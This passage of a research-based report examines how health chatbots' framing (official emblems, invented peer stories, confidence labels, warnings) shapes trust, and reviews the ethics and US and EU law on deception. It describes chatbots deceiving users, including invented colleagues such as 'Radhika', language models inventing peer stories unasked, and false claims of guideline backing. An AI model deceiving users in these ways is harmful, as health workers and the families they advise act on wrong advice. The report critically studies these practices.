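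A label might matter more when a chatbot gives a bare instruction, because the user has less other evidence to judge it by. Suppose a user thinks two options are equally likely to be right, and a chatbot recommends one without giving a reason. If the label leads her to expect the chatbot to be right 60% of the time, she should be 60% sure of its choice; if a more impressive label leads her to expect 80%, she should be 80% sure. If the chatbot also gives an argument strong enough to multiply the odds that its choice is right by ten, she should be 94% sure with the first label and 98% sure with the second, so the label's effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

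This can't be the whole explanation, because people who believe in a conspiracy theory start out disagreeing with the AI. Someone who gives the AI's view only a 10% chance of being right would, after the same argument, be 63% sure of it with the first label and 82% sure with the second. The label should therefore still matter a great deal, but it did not in Boissin and colleagues' experiment.

Perhaps people use a source mainly to guess whether there are good reasons for a claim, and learn little more from it once they can read the reasons themselves. "Give BCG at birth" comes with no reasons, so an ASHA can judge it only by what she knows and who seems to be speaking. This explanation would fit the large differences between framings in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, where most answers were a sentence or two long. It is conjecture, and a proper test would vary the label and the argument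 in the same experiment.

Labels can change how people judge a source without changing how much it persuades them. In Greussing and colleagues' second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information about sunscreen, attributed to either ChatAI or a scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11) and his information as more credible (5.38, compared with 4.96). The researchers did not measure whether people's views of the sunscreen changed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people rated an AI author as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

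The choice of labels also matters. Most of these experiments compared an AI label with a human one, and neither has the authority of a health department. The same review describes a study in which people preferred vaccine messages labelled as coming from human authorities, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to messages labelled as coming from an AI. An official emblem could therefore have an effect that the word "human" does not.

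### Warnings

In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, tested a warning on government websites. In the trial, reported in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), 5,019 UK adults used a government web page to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's health. A control group had only the page. The other four groups also had a chatbot, which was either a small pop-up, a pop-up with a cartoon character, a large panel across the top of the page, or the same panel with an opening message about how the chatbot worked and the limits of AI advice.

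| Share of participants | No chatbot | Two pop-up versions | Large panel | Large panel with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that AI is trustworthy | 46% | 53% and 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Found the information trustworthy | 92% | 92% and 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Supported government use of AI for such tasks | 63% | 72% and 75% | 77% | 77% |

The warning made almost no difference to any of these opinions, but having a chatbot on the page increased trust in AI by 7 to 13 percentage points. BIT's article about the trial gives different figures for trust in AI (63% with a chatbot and 56% without) and does not explain the discrepancy. BIT suggests that people may have trusted the AI more because they saw it on a government website, but the trial had no unofficial website for comparison.

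The trial can't show whether the warning made people better at catching errors, because BIT found no inaccurate answers when it reviewed the conversations. The groups with a chatbot still scored slightly lower on the questions than the control group, perhaps because the chatbot distracted them from a short page that already contained the answers. Only about 40% of people who could message the chatbot did so.

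Greussing and colleagues' disclaimer was similarly weak. It warned that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. It did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of participants (55%) failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer, but excluding them did not change the result. Since ChatAI's information was correct, a large drop in trust would not have been an improvement.

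A more specific warning might work better. Warren and colleagues tested labels that showed how confident a chatbot was or which sources it had used. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of an answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, for example giving a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most labels indicated high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right.

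On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers with high-confidence labels 3.77 and answers with low-confidence labels 3.62. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers look more accurate too. People barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63. They were more sceptical of medical answers, whichever label they saw.

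The type of label also had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. This makes sense, because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need a label to help them judge it. Outside an experiment, users often never find out whether an answer was right, so small effects on first impressions could last.

A confidence label can also discourage checking. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right, or the share of it that was accurate.

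Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings in everyday use. They built a browser extension that sends each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which checks it for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and likely hallucinations. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without telling the 45 participants. In the second week, it found problems in 44% of replies and showed participants a flag under each of those replies.

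Between the two weeks, participants' ratings of how often chatbots were correct fell slightly but significantly, from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5. Their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed (3.27 to 3.20, not significant). All but one agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of problem replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, which was not a significant difference. In the survey, they also reported doing less of all five kinds of checking, although only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was significant.

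This may be partly because people found the absence of a flag reassuring. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Such reassurance is risky because, in testing, the checking model's verdicts on whether a conversation contained a problem matched those of human judges only 75% of the time. The study had no group that went two weeks without flags, so some of the changes could have had other causes.

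### Repeated use

How the effects of these cues change over months of use is mostly conjecture. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the effects of both voices could grow, as a peer voice builds rapport and an official one gains authority. People might also learn from repeated errors when to be careful.

Experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' study, whether the chatbot's first answer was right did not significantly affect how much people agreed with it later, but nobody told them the correct answers. Warren and colleagues did tell participants, and among those who had seen a confidence label, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by an average of 1.42 after a wrong one.

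If these changes simply added up, which is a strong assumption, one discovered error would cancel about three right answers. Trust would then grow as long as the chatbot seemed right more than about 76% of the time. Because an undiscovered error would count as a right answer, trust could keep growing among users who can't recognise mistakes, even if the chatbot made many.

In Yazan and colleagues' data, frequent users trusted chatbots more, which was associated with worse performance on wrong answers, but they also knew more about chatbots, which was associated with better performance. Frequent users are therefore not necessarily safer or more vulnerable than other users. Greussing and colleagues also found that frequent users considered ChatAI more trustworthy. Neither study can show whether use increased trust or trusting people used chatbots more.

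Elangovan and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, asking participants about their habits two to three weeks after the flags had stopped. Of the 45 participants, 26 said they now verified answers more than before the study, 17 said about as much and two said less. The researchers did not log behaviour during those weeks, and people who have just taken part in a study of AI risks may feel they ought to report being careful. Some participants also said they sometimes forgot to check without the flags.

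The most useful evidence on official framing would come from giving ASHAs the same chatbot for several months and adding the official framing for a random half. Researchers could include a few harmless errors early and late in that period and correct them immediately. If the official framing works because it is unfamiliar, its advantage should shrink over time, but if it works by reminding ASHAs of their training, the advantage could last as long as they keep reading the reference to guidelines.

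## When framing becomes manipulation or deception

Whether a health department may use a framing cue depends partly on how the cue works, even if an experiment shows that it makes health workers safer. Philosophers distinguish between persuading, nudging, manipulating and deceiving someone.

### Four ways to influence someone

Persuasion here means giving someone reasons. A chatbot persuades an ASHA if it explains why a baby should have BCG early and she finds the explanation convincing.

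Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts apples at eye level. Schmidt and Engelen (2020) use this definition in *The ethics of nudging*, but do not count merely giving information as nudging. An emblem is hard to classify because it can both show an ASHA who made the chatbot and make her more likely to follow it at a glance.

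Manipulation has no agreed definition, but most of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fall into three groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by influencing her without her noticing. This covers subliminal advertising but not nagging, which is hard to miss. In the second, manipulation is trickery, an attempt to give someone a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This covers Iago making Othello jealous without cause, but not open peer pressure. In the third, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because she is afraid of upsetting her doctor.

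The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition of manipulation covers every case, and treats it as a matter of degree. Laws that restrict manipulation define it in their own ways. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, in practice, agreeing on the word often matters less than identifying the feature people object to and asking whether it is really a problem.

Deception is easier to define than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without saying anything, for instance by wearing a police uniform when she is not an officer. She can also deceive by saying something true. An academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." may want the staff to take her for a wealthy physician. Philosophers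 call a true but misleading statement like this a palter.

The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception more broadly, so that the deceiver does not have to think the belief he causes is false, as long as he does not think it is true. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a traveller that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous.

### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five ways of presenting the same vaccination advice.

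| Case | What the user will probably believe | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| The Health Department's own emblem on an accurate chatbot | The department stands behind the answers | No, if the department does stand behind them |
| The department's own emblem on an unreliable chatbot | The department has made sure the answers are dependable | Yes, if the department uses the emblem to suggest this without believing it |
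| An emblem borrowed by an impostor | The department runs the chatbot | Yes, even if every answer is right |
| A composite peer | One woman had this problem and solved it this way | Yes, unless the chatbot explains that it has combined several people's experiences |
| An invented peer | A real colleague did this | Yes, unless the chatbot makes clear that she is fictional |

When a department puts its emblem on its own chatbot, the emblem truthfully shows who is behind the product, but it can still mislead people about how accurate the answers are. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, users are misled if the emblem makes them think it is always right, but not if they think it is usually right. A department that has never asked users what they infer from the emblem does not know which they believe.

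When the Government Digital Service found that people took the GOV.UK crown as a sign that its chatbot was trustworthy, it gave the chatbot a different look. If it had kept the crown and said nothing, some philosophers would have called this deception by omission, because the service would have knowingly let a false belief continue. Others use "deception" only when someone acts to cause or sustain the false belief.

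An impostor who copies an official emblem deceives the user even if the advice is right, because she has a false belief about who is advising her and who is responsible for mistakes. If she had known, she might have preferred to ask someone else.

### The argument against invented peers

The case against the invented Radhika can be set out in four steps:

1. An ASHA who reads that Radhika gave certain advice takes this as testimony, a report of something that really happened.
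2. The deployer knows that Radhika does not exist.
3. Deliberately giving someone a false belief in order to influence her decision is deception.
4. Deception is wrong unless something justifies it.

Some evidence suggests that ASHAs take peer stories as testimony. In a pilot study, Wadhwa and colleagues asked five ASHAs who was speaking through each chatbot, and all five identified the peer version as a fellow ASHA sharing her own story. They may have been describing a character without believing that she existed. But one woman in the main study accepted a false rule about a vaccine because a colleague had apparently given the same advice, which makes little sense unless she thought the colleague was real. The researchers corrected such beliefs at the end of each session, but nobody would correct them for users of a working chatbot.

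People do not take every story as testimony, however. According to Carson, a speaker lies only when she guarantees that what she says is true, and actors on a stage give no such guarantee. A chatbot that introduces Radhika as "a made-up example" does not give one either, so it deceives nobody who reads the introduction. A notice in the terms of service would not be enough, because an ASHA reading a message between home visits has probably not seen it.

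Some fictions may be obvious without a label. In the experiment on exercise, people did not rate a computer counsellor as significantly more dishonest when it claimed a human past, perhaps because they knew it could not have had one. But people might mistake a fictional ASHA called Radhika for a real person, because an ASHA with that name could easily work nearby.

If a deployer's staff made up a peer, the deployer knows she is fictional. But a language model can also invent a peer whom nobody at the deployer asked for. Philosophers disagree about whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. Some say it can in a looser sense of the word, while others ask whether its designers took enough care to prevent manipulation.

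The deployer's own responsibility is easier to assess. A company that instructs a model to write about "a colleague who had the same problem", without giving it any real cases, knows that the colleague will be fictional. A company that asked only for friendly answers may not know at first that the model is inventing such stories. If it leaves them in place after reading the conversations or receiving a complaint, it does so deliberately.

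An invented peer story can mislead an ASHA even if, as a deployer might point out, what she comes to believe is probably true. India has around a million ASHAs, and some have surely kept counselling a family that resisted. But the story is evidence of this only if someone actually reported it. Philosophers have a similar puzzle in which Alyce puts a fake rabbit in her friend Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake and reports that she is looking at a rabbit. She is right that her garden contains a rabbit, but wrong about what she is looking at. In the same way, an ASHA may be right that some colleague did this and wrong that the chatbot is passing on that colleague's experience.

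Composite peer stories raise a milder version of the same problem. Each part may be true, but the claim that one woman experienced all of it is false. A sentence explaining that the story combines several women's experiences would easily correct this.

Better health might still justify the deception. The jurist Hugo Grotius thought that someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood does him no wrong, because we can presume the friend would consent for his own benefit. Critics object that this kind of view excuses too much. His reasoning also fits the ASHAs badly, because the chatbot would deceive them while the benefit would go mainly to the families they advise.

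Most philosophers accept that a great enough benefit can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Routine health advice rarely involves such an emergency. ASHAs also followed nearly all of the peer chatbot's wrong answers, so a deception that helped one family could harm another. And a department that wants the benefits of peer stories can collect true ones from its own workers.

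### Whether a true cue can manipulate

A stricter critic would object even to a genuine emblem on an accurate chatbot. An ASHA who accepts the BCG schedule because she recognises the emblem has not considered any medical reason for it. The critic would call this manipulation because the emblem influenced her by bypassing her reasoning.

The philosopher Neil Levy disputes that attention to sources bypasses reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably helps people deliberate better. Weighing a claim by its source very plausibly qualifies, since people probably have this ability because it helped them. An ASHA can't verify everything she hears, so she would reason worse if she ignored whether a claim came from her health department or a stranger. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy goes further and argues that well-designed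 nudges work by giving people reasons.

Some of these cues may still be unacceptable. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) accepts that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well, but warns that designers can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. For example, an ASHA could reason sensibly from an official emblem to a decision that mainly helps the department meet a target. In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to another critic, Levy (2017) grants at most that nudges meant to make people more responsive to evidence may threaten autonomy in certain uses and circumstances. Having a chatbot imitate a trusted person could be one such use.

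Another defence is that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a chatbot has to have some name and tone. But people still have to justify how they use influence they can't avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers in a crowded subway car but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

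Schmidt and Engelen agree that deliberate influence raises ethical questions that accidental influence does not. They add that the realistic alternative is often somebody else's deliberate influence, such as a company's marketing. This is true of chatbots, since somebody chose even the plain robot picture. But this defence of deliberate influence covers only choices a deployer has to make, such as which picture to use. It does not cover inventing a colleague, which is never necessary.

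Another defence is that a method is permissible if users would accept it once they knew about it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that a government can nudge people without imposing its will on them if the nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Schmidt and Engelen review surveys which suggest that people tend to accept nudges when they share the goal and identify with the institution doing the nudging.

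Whether users would accept a cue depends heavily on how the deployer describes it. ASHAs would probably accept "we show the department's emblem because its doctors approved these answers". They might object to "we show the emblem because you are more likely to obey when you see it", although both could be true of the same chatbot. A fair test would require telling them how the cue is supposed to work and how often the chatbot is wrong.

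### Trust that depends on accountability

These defences do not cover a case in which the user reasons sensibly, the deployer means well and the cue still misleads. Levy notes that a mental mechanism may improve reasoning only in the domain it is designed for. ASHAs trust their colleagues because doing so usually works, partly because colleagues are accountable. A colleague who gives bad advice will hear about it, may have to explain herself and could lose the respect of people she sees every week. Wadhwa et al. warn that a chatbot can imitate a colleague and receive the same trust without this accountability.

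Suppose an ASHA has a sensible rule of checking advice before acting on it unless she is at least 80% sure it is right. Her colleagues are right about such questions 90% of the time, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. If the chatbot speaks as a chatbot and she knows how often it is right, she checks its answers. If it speaks as a colleague, she assumes it is as reliable as one and does not check, so three in ten of the answers she acts on are wrong.

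It is rational to rely on a colleague, but this chatbot is not one, and its deployer cannot argue that it had to use a colleague's voice. If ASHAs learned that the advice did not come from a colleague, many would probably stop treating it as if it did.

The same reasoning suggests how a deployer could use peer stories honestly. If Radhika is real, has agreed to be quoted by the chatbot and is willing to answer questions, much of the usual accountability remains. A department can similarly support its emblem by correcting errors publicly and naming someone to handle complaints. An emblem that nobody answers for gains unearned trust, much as an imitation colleague does, even if the department permitted its use.

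### Official framing as a safety measure

The Rajasthan results also offer some support for official framing. ASHAs followed far fewer wrong answers when the chatbot cited the Health Department, and wrong answers can harm families who had no say in the chatbot's wording. A department may therefore have good reason to use the official version even though ASHAs like it least. They can still reject the advice, and on this evidence they use that freedom well. But this was one small experiment, and official framing may be less safe for people who do not already know the rules.

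Whether framing is manipulative also depends on how it works. Framing that reminds an ASHA of her training helps her reason, so it is hard to call manipulative. But if it works by making her feel that a superior is watching, it is closer to the pressure on a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor. One ASHA complained that the official chatbot seemed to be checking her. Some pressure may be acceptable in a tool for health workers, who already answer to supervisors, but would be harder to defend in a chatbot for patients.

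More seriously, the wrong official answers made false claims about the guidelines. This was legitimate in an experiment that ended with an explanation. But a department running a real chatbot could not honestly add "according to Health Department guidelines" to every answer, because the phrase would be false whenever the chatbot got the guidelines wrong.

An honest department would have to check that each answer matched a guideline before citing that guideline. This check would catch many errors before any ASHA saw them. The experiment cannot show how much more protection the official wording would add.

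### Switching voices

Wadhwa and colleagues propose combining the appeal of the peer voice with the safety of the official one. Their chatbot would adapt its voice to how serious and sensitive the question is, how confident the model is, how the conversation is developing and how experienced the user is. It would use the peer voice with newer users and with those asking short, unrelated questions. It would switch to the official voice, and show the relevant guideline first, when a user's questions began to focus on one issue or turned to supplies, doses or referrals.

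The chatbot would also change its wording, perhaps saying "you must" about a vaccination schedule and "best practice is usually" about a contested question. The researchers suggest a hybrid answer that combines a peer's story with official guidance, for example by describing how Radhika kept counselling a hesitant family and adding that this follows the guidelines. If the user mentioned distance or a family's refusal, the chatbot would acknowledge the obstacle and suggest a next step that could work locally. The researchers have not yet tested any of these designs.

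Parts of the proposal would inform users. A citation tells an ASHA where the advice comes from. Softer wording can tell her that an answer is less certain, if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also want the chatbot to admit when it is unsure, briefly explain what its advice is based on and let users report mistakes.

Suppose the chatbot takes an answer from the official guidelines and attributes it to Radhika when an ASHA seems curious, but to the department when she seems ready to act. The source is the same both times, and the attribution changes only because the software has guessed at her state of mind. She has no way of knowing this, and to that extent the design steers her covertly. A deployer could avoid this by having the chatbot cite guidelines only for advice that comes from them and quote only real colleagues. The chatbot could still choose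 which of two true sources to mention first.

The proposed rules might also expose the wrong people to the peer voice. They would give it to newer users in particular, to encourage them to explore and learn, but a new worker could easily act the next day on the answer to a question she asked out of curiosity. Less experienced ASHAs trusted the peer chatbot most, following 97.4% of its advice, although differences by experience were not statistically significant.

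The rules can also conflict. When a family refuses a referral, the subject calls for the official voice, but the refusal calls for practical advice drawn from peers. The hybrid answer might resolve this, but it makes one factual claim about the guidelines and another about Radhika, and both must be true.

The effect of telling users about the switching would depend on why each voice works. A department could explain that it cites guidelines when answering questions about doses so that ASHAs can compare the answer with their training. This explanation might strengthen the official voice's effect if the voice works as a reminder, but could weaken it if the voice works because its style is unfamiliar or makes people feel watched. Telling users that Radhika is fictional would remove her value as evidence, though the method in her story might still be useful.

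Some influence survives disclosure. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that disclosed its aim to persuade still reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but it relied on facts and arguments. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. If they are right, an ASHA might find it easy to reject an official-sounding answer without knowing why the chatbot used that tone. But she would still need to know the answer's real source to judge how much weight it deserved.

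### Chatbots as salespeople

Gulati and Oliver consider deployers less benevolent than a health department, which at least wants its workers to give correct advice. They compare chatbots to salespeople, noting that research on selling associates trust with traits such as empathy, attentive listening, adaptable communication and product knowledge. Chatbots can imitate many of these traits with fluent language, politeness and replies that fit what the user has just said, but unlike human salespeople, they have no moral accountability. Gulati and Oliver see this tension growing as companies announce plans to put advertising in chatbots' answers.

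They also argue that making a system more trustworthy can reduce people's trust in it. The European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI include transparency and accountability. A chatbot that fully met them might lose users' trust, because honest information about its errors and its use of personal data would make it seem less competent. A company that judged its chatbot by trust ratings would then have a reason to reveal less.

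This is a conceptual argument, and the experimental evidence on it is mixed. Zhou, Tu and colleagues found that fuller explanations of a chatbot's risks lowered trust. Admitting uncertainty, however, hardly affected trust in the cancer prognosis tool.

The comparison with salespeople is most useful for showing that a framing cue can hide a motive to sell. A customer who knows that someone is selling to her can discount some of what she hears. She is less likely to do this when a shop's chatbot passes on the experience of "another mother", because another mother seems to have nothing to sell. The comparison fits a health department less well, although departments also have aims, such as meeting vaccination targets, that a family may not share.

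### How people judge organisations that deceive

Deception can also damage the deployer if people find out. *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* (McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues, 2023) examines companies that let customers believe a chatbot was a human employee. Companies are tempted to do this because customers tend to cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a chatbot.

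In the first experiment, 155 people read about a company whose voice chatbot sounded exactly like a person. Some read that the company told its customers about the chatbot, others read that it did not, and a control group read nothing about this. In the second, 178 full-time employees joined a simulated company that they believed included other participants. A supervisor instructed them to tell customers about the chatbot, instructed them to keep it secret, or said nothing on the subject. Ratings were on seven-point scales.

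| | Company is open | Nothing said | Company hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' trust in the company | 4.90 | 4.41 | 4.06 |
| Outsiders' rating of its ethics | 5.10 | 4.39 | 3.83 |
| Employees' trust in the company | 4.77 | 4.48 | 3.69 |
| Employees who would leave if they could | 10% | 18% | 53% |

Hiding the chatbot made the company seem less ethical to both employees and outsiders. It also lowered employees' trust, but outsiders did not trust the secretive company significantly less than the one they had read nothing about (p = 0.156). Openness did raise outsiders' trust above the level in the control group.

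The other two experiments tested whether the deception harmed the job prospects of a company's former employees. In one, 104 participants acted as managers filling a vacancy. McGuire and colleagues report that 27 would hire a candidate from an open company and 12 would hire one from a deceptive company. They give these figures as 69% and 31%, which are shares of the 39 people who said yes. Their test statistics imply groups of 43 and 61, so the hiring rates would be 63% and 20%. In the other experiment, with 50 professional recruiters in China, the rates were 88% and 24%, and the recruiters offered the candidate from the deceptive company about 1,060 yuan a month less.

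These effects are large, but the wording encouraged them. Recruiters read that the company's employees were known for deceiving customers, so they did not have to decide whether the practice was deceptive. No participant talked to a chatbot, and the researchers excluded 57 of the 161 participants in the first hiring experiment for failing attention checks. The deception was also about whether the speaker was human. People might be more forgiving if the invented peer appeared in a chatbot that was open about being one, or less forgiving if they had acted on the peer's advice.

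If the hiring results do carry over, ASHAs could suffer for a deception they knew nothing about. An ASHA who tells a family what Radhika did is vouching for a story she believes. If the family later learned that Radhika never existed, they might trust the ASHA less, even though the deployer deceived them both.

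## Laws and company rules on false authority and invented testimonials

A company that copies an official emblem or invents a colleague's testimonial may be breaking the law. Legislators wrote few of the relevant laws with chatbots in mind. Most of these laws prohibit false claims about who is speaking or who approves of a product, and none of those discussed below would stop a truthful chatbot from using directive wording such as "you must".

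| Cue | Main US rules | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Official emblem | Federal rule on impersonation, laws on official insignia | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
| Claimed health licence | State laws, such as California's AB 489 | National laws on protected professions |
| Peer story | Federal rule on reviews and testimonials | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
| Any deceptive technique | General ban on deceptive business practices | AI Act, if significant harm is likely |

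### Copied emblems

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued the *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. In commerce, the rule prohibits posing as a government body or misrepresenting that such a body endorses a product. The false claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people do about goods or services. The rule took effect in April 2024, and eCFR's *Title 16 Commercial Practices*, the government's online index of these regulations, still listed it in June 2026.

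This rule clearly covers a copied emblem on a commercial chatbot. The FTC's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) lists putting a government seal on a website as an example of what the rule prohibits. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but to obtain civil penalties it must show that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied that it knew.

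Such impersonation was already illegal, according to the FTC, but a Supreme Court decision had made it harder to recover victims' money. The rule gives the agency a faster way to recover it.

In the FTC's experience, false claims of official backing matter to people deciding whether to trust an impersonator. An impostor might still argue that a copied logo is not material, since Recchia and colleagues found that logos barely affected trust in a cancer tool. But that result may not apply to a message from a stranger, because the recipient has no doctor to vouch for it and may have only the emblem to go on.

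The rule defines "government" as including federal, state, local and tribal bodies, and does not mention foreign ones, so it might not cover an American app that copied the emblem of India's health ministry. The FTC could still argue that the ministry counts as a "business", which the rule defines as any entity that provides goods or services. It could instead use the general ban on deceptive practices.

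The FTC also considered making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, others would use for impersonation. This might have covered a company that sold a language model to an impostor. The FTC later decided not to proceed with the proposal for the time being.

Separate US laws protect particular insignia. Section 713 of the federal criminal code prohibits knowingly displaying the Great Seal of the United States in a way that falsely suggests government approval. Section 1140 of the Social Security Act covers names and emblems associated with Social Security, Medicare and the Department of Health and Human Services. A disclaimer of any link with the government is no defence under Section 1140, so a health app can't display the department's emblem prominently and rely on small print to deny the link.

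The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product. A regulator therefore does not have to show that the emblem was likely to influence anyone, whereas an American court may need to consider whether a copied emblem changes behaviour.

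The Directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their work, so it would normally not cover a European health worker who used a chatbot on the job, as ASHAs do. Neither set of rules would usually govern a chatbot in Rajasthan, but India has its own law against improper use of the state emblem.

### Claims to hold a health licence

California already prohibited people from calling themselves doctors or nurses without a licence, but those laws explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). A company could argue that its software had made the claim. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) closed this gap from 1 January 2026 in two ways:

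- The existing bans on protected titles now apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or its operation.
- An AI system may not use any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing its advice.

Each use is a separate violation, so a company whose chatbot signed 1,000 replies "Anna, RN" (registered nurse) could face 1,000 violations, even if every reply was medically correct. The state's licensing boards enforce the law and can seek court orders to stop the practice.

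How the law treats a peer story depends on its wording. "Anna, a registered nurse, recommends that you rest" implies that a nurse is giving the advice. "Anna, a registered nurse, rested when she had flu" only describes a nurse's experience, so the company could argue that the advice still comes from the chatbot, though users may not notice the difference.

The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* interprets the law broadly, warning against clinical terminology, or any other representation, that could lead people to believe an AI system is acting as a licensed psychologist. On that interpretation, a chatbot could break the law without using a title. But the statute requires a term, letter or phrase, so a calm, expert tone alone probably would not violate it.

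Some states go further and restrict what chatbots may do, so a chatbot that honestly introduced itself as unlicensed software could still break the law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois, for example, prohibits using chatbots to facilitate clinical decisions in mental health services, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Risks of Using GenAI for Mental Health Services* (2025).

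### Invented peers and customers

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits a business from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the person giving it exists or has used the product. A shop would break this rule if its chatbot invented "another mother" who loved a pushchair. The rule has applied since October 2024, and the FTC can seek civil penalties for violations, as it reminded companies in a December 2025 warning letter.

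The rule does not cover most of the peer stories in the experiments on health chatbots, because it defines a testimonial as an advertising or promotional message that seems to reflect a customer's experience. Radhika isn't promoting anything for sale when she passes on the BCG vaccine schedule, and a health department isn't a business. The rule would apply if a private company invented Radhika to praise its app.

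The EU Directive has a similar limit. It prohibits false consumer reviews and endorsements that traders use to promote products, so it would cover the pushchair but probably not the vaccination schedule.

No special rule covers majority claims such as "84% of ASHAs in your block". A company that makes up such a figure may still break the general US ban on claims that are material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The EU Directive has a general ban on misleading claims too. These general rules can also apply to an invented peer, but the regulator has more to prove.

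### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. A company that violates the article can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception. All of the following conditions must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that develops a chatbot and the organisation that deploys it.
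2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be to the user, another person or a group.

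The fifth condition protects people who never use the chatbot. If an ASHA in Europe gave a baby the wrong dose because of a deceptive chatbot, the harm to the baby would count.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The second condition includes the word "purposefully", but the third is met if the technique has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective.

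The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as excluding ordinary persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. In one example, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous exercise, such as training without rest or water. The ban may apply if users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. The guidelines are non-binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out, so courts may interpret the Act differently.

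The fourth condition may be the hardest to prove, because a regulator has to compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment shows what such evidence might look like. ASHAs followed 94% of wrong answers with the peer story and 55% with the neutral version. If the story never made anyone more careful, about 42% of those who followed a wrong answer with the story would have rejected it in the neutral version. This group average would not identify which individuals the story had misled.

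A regulator would have much weaker evidence against a copied logo. If the logo changes trust as little as the logos on the cancer tool did, the regulator would struggle to show that it distorted anyone's decision, even though displaying it broke the law on emblems.

### One chatbot under both sets of rules

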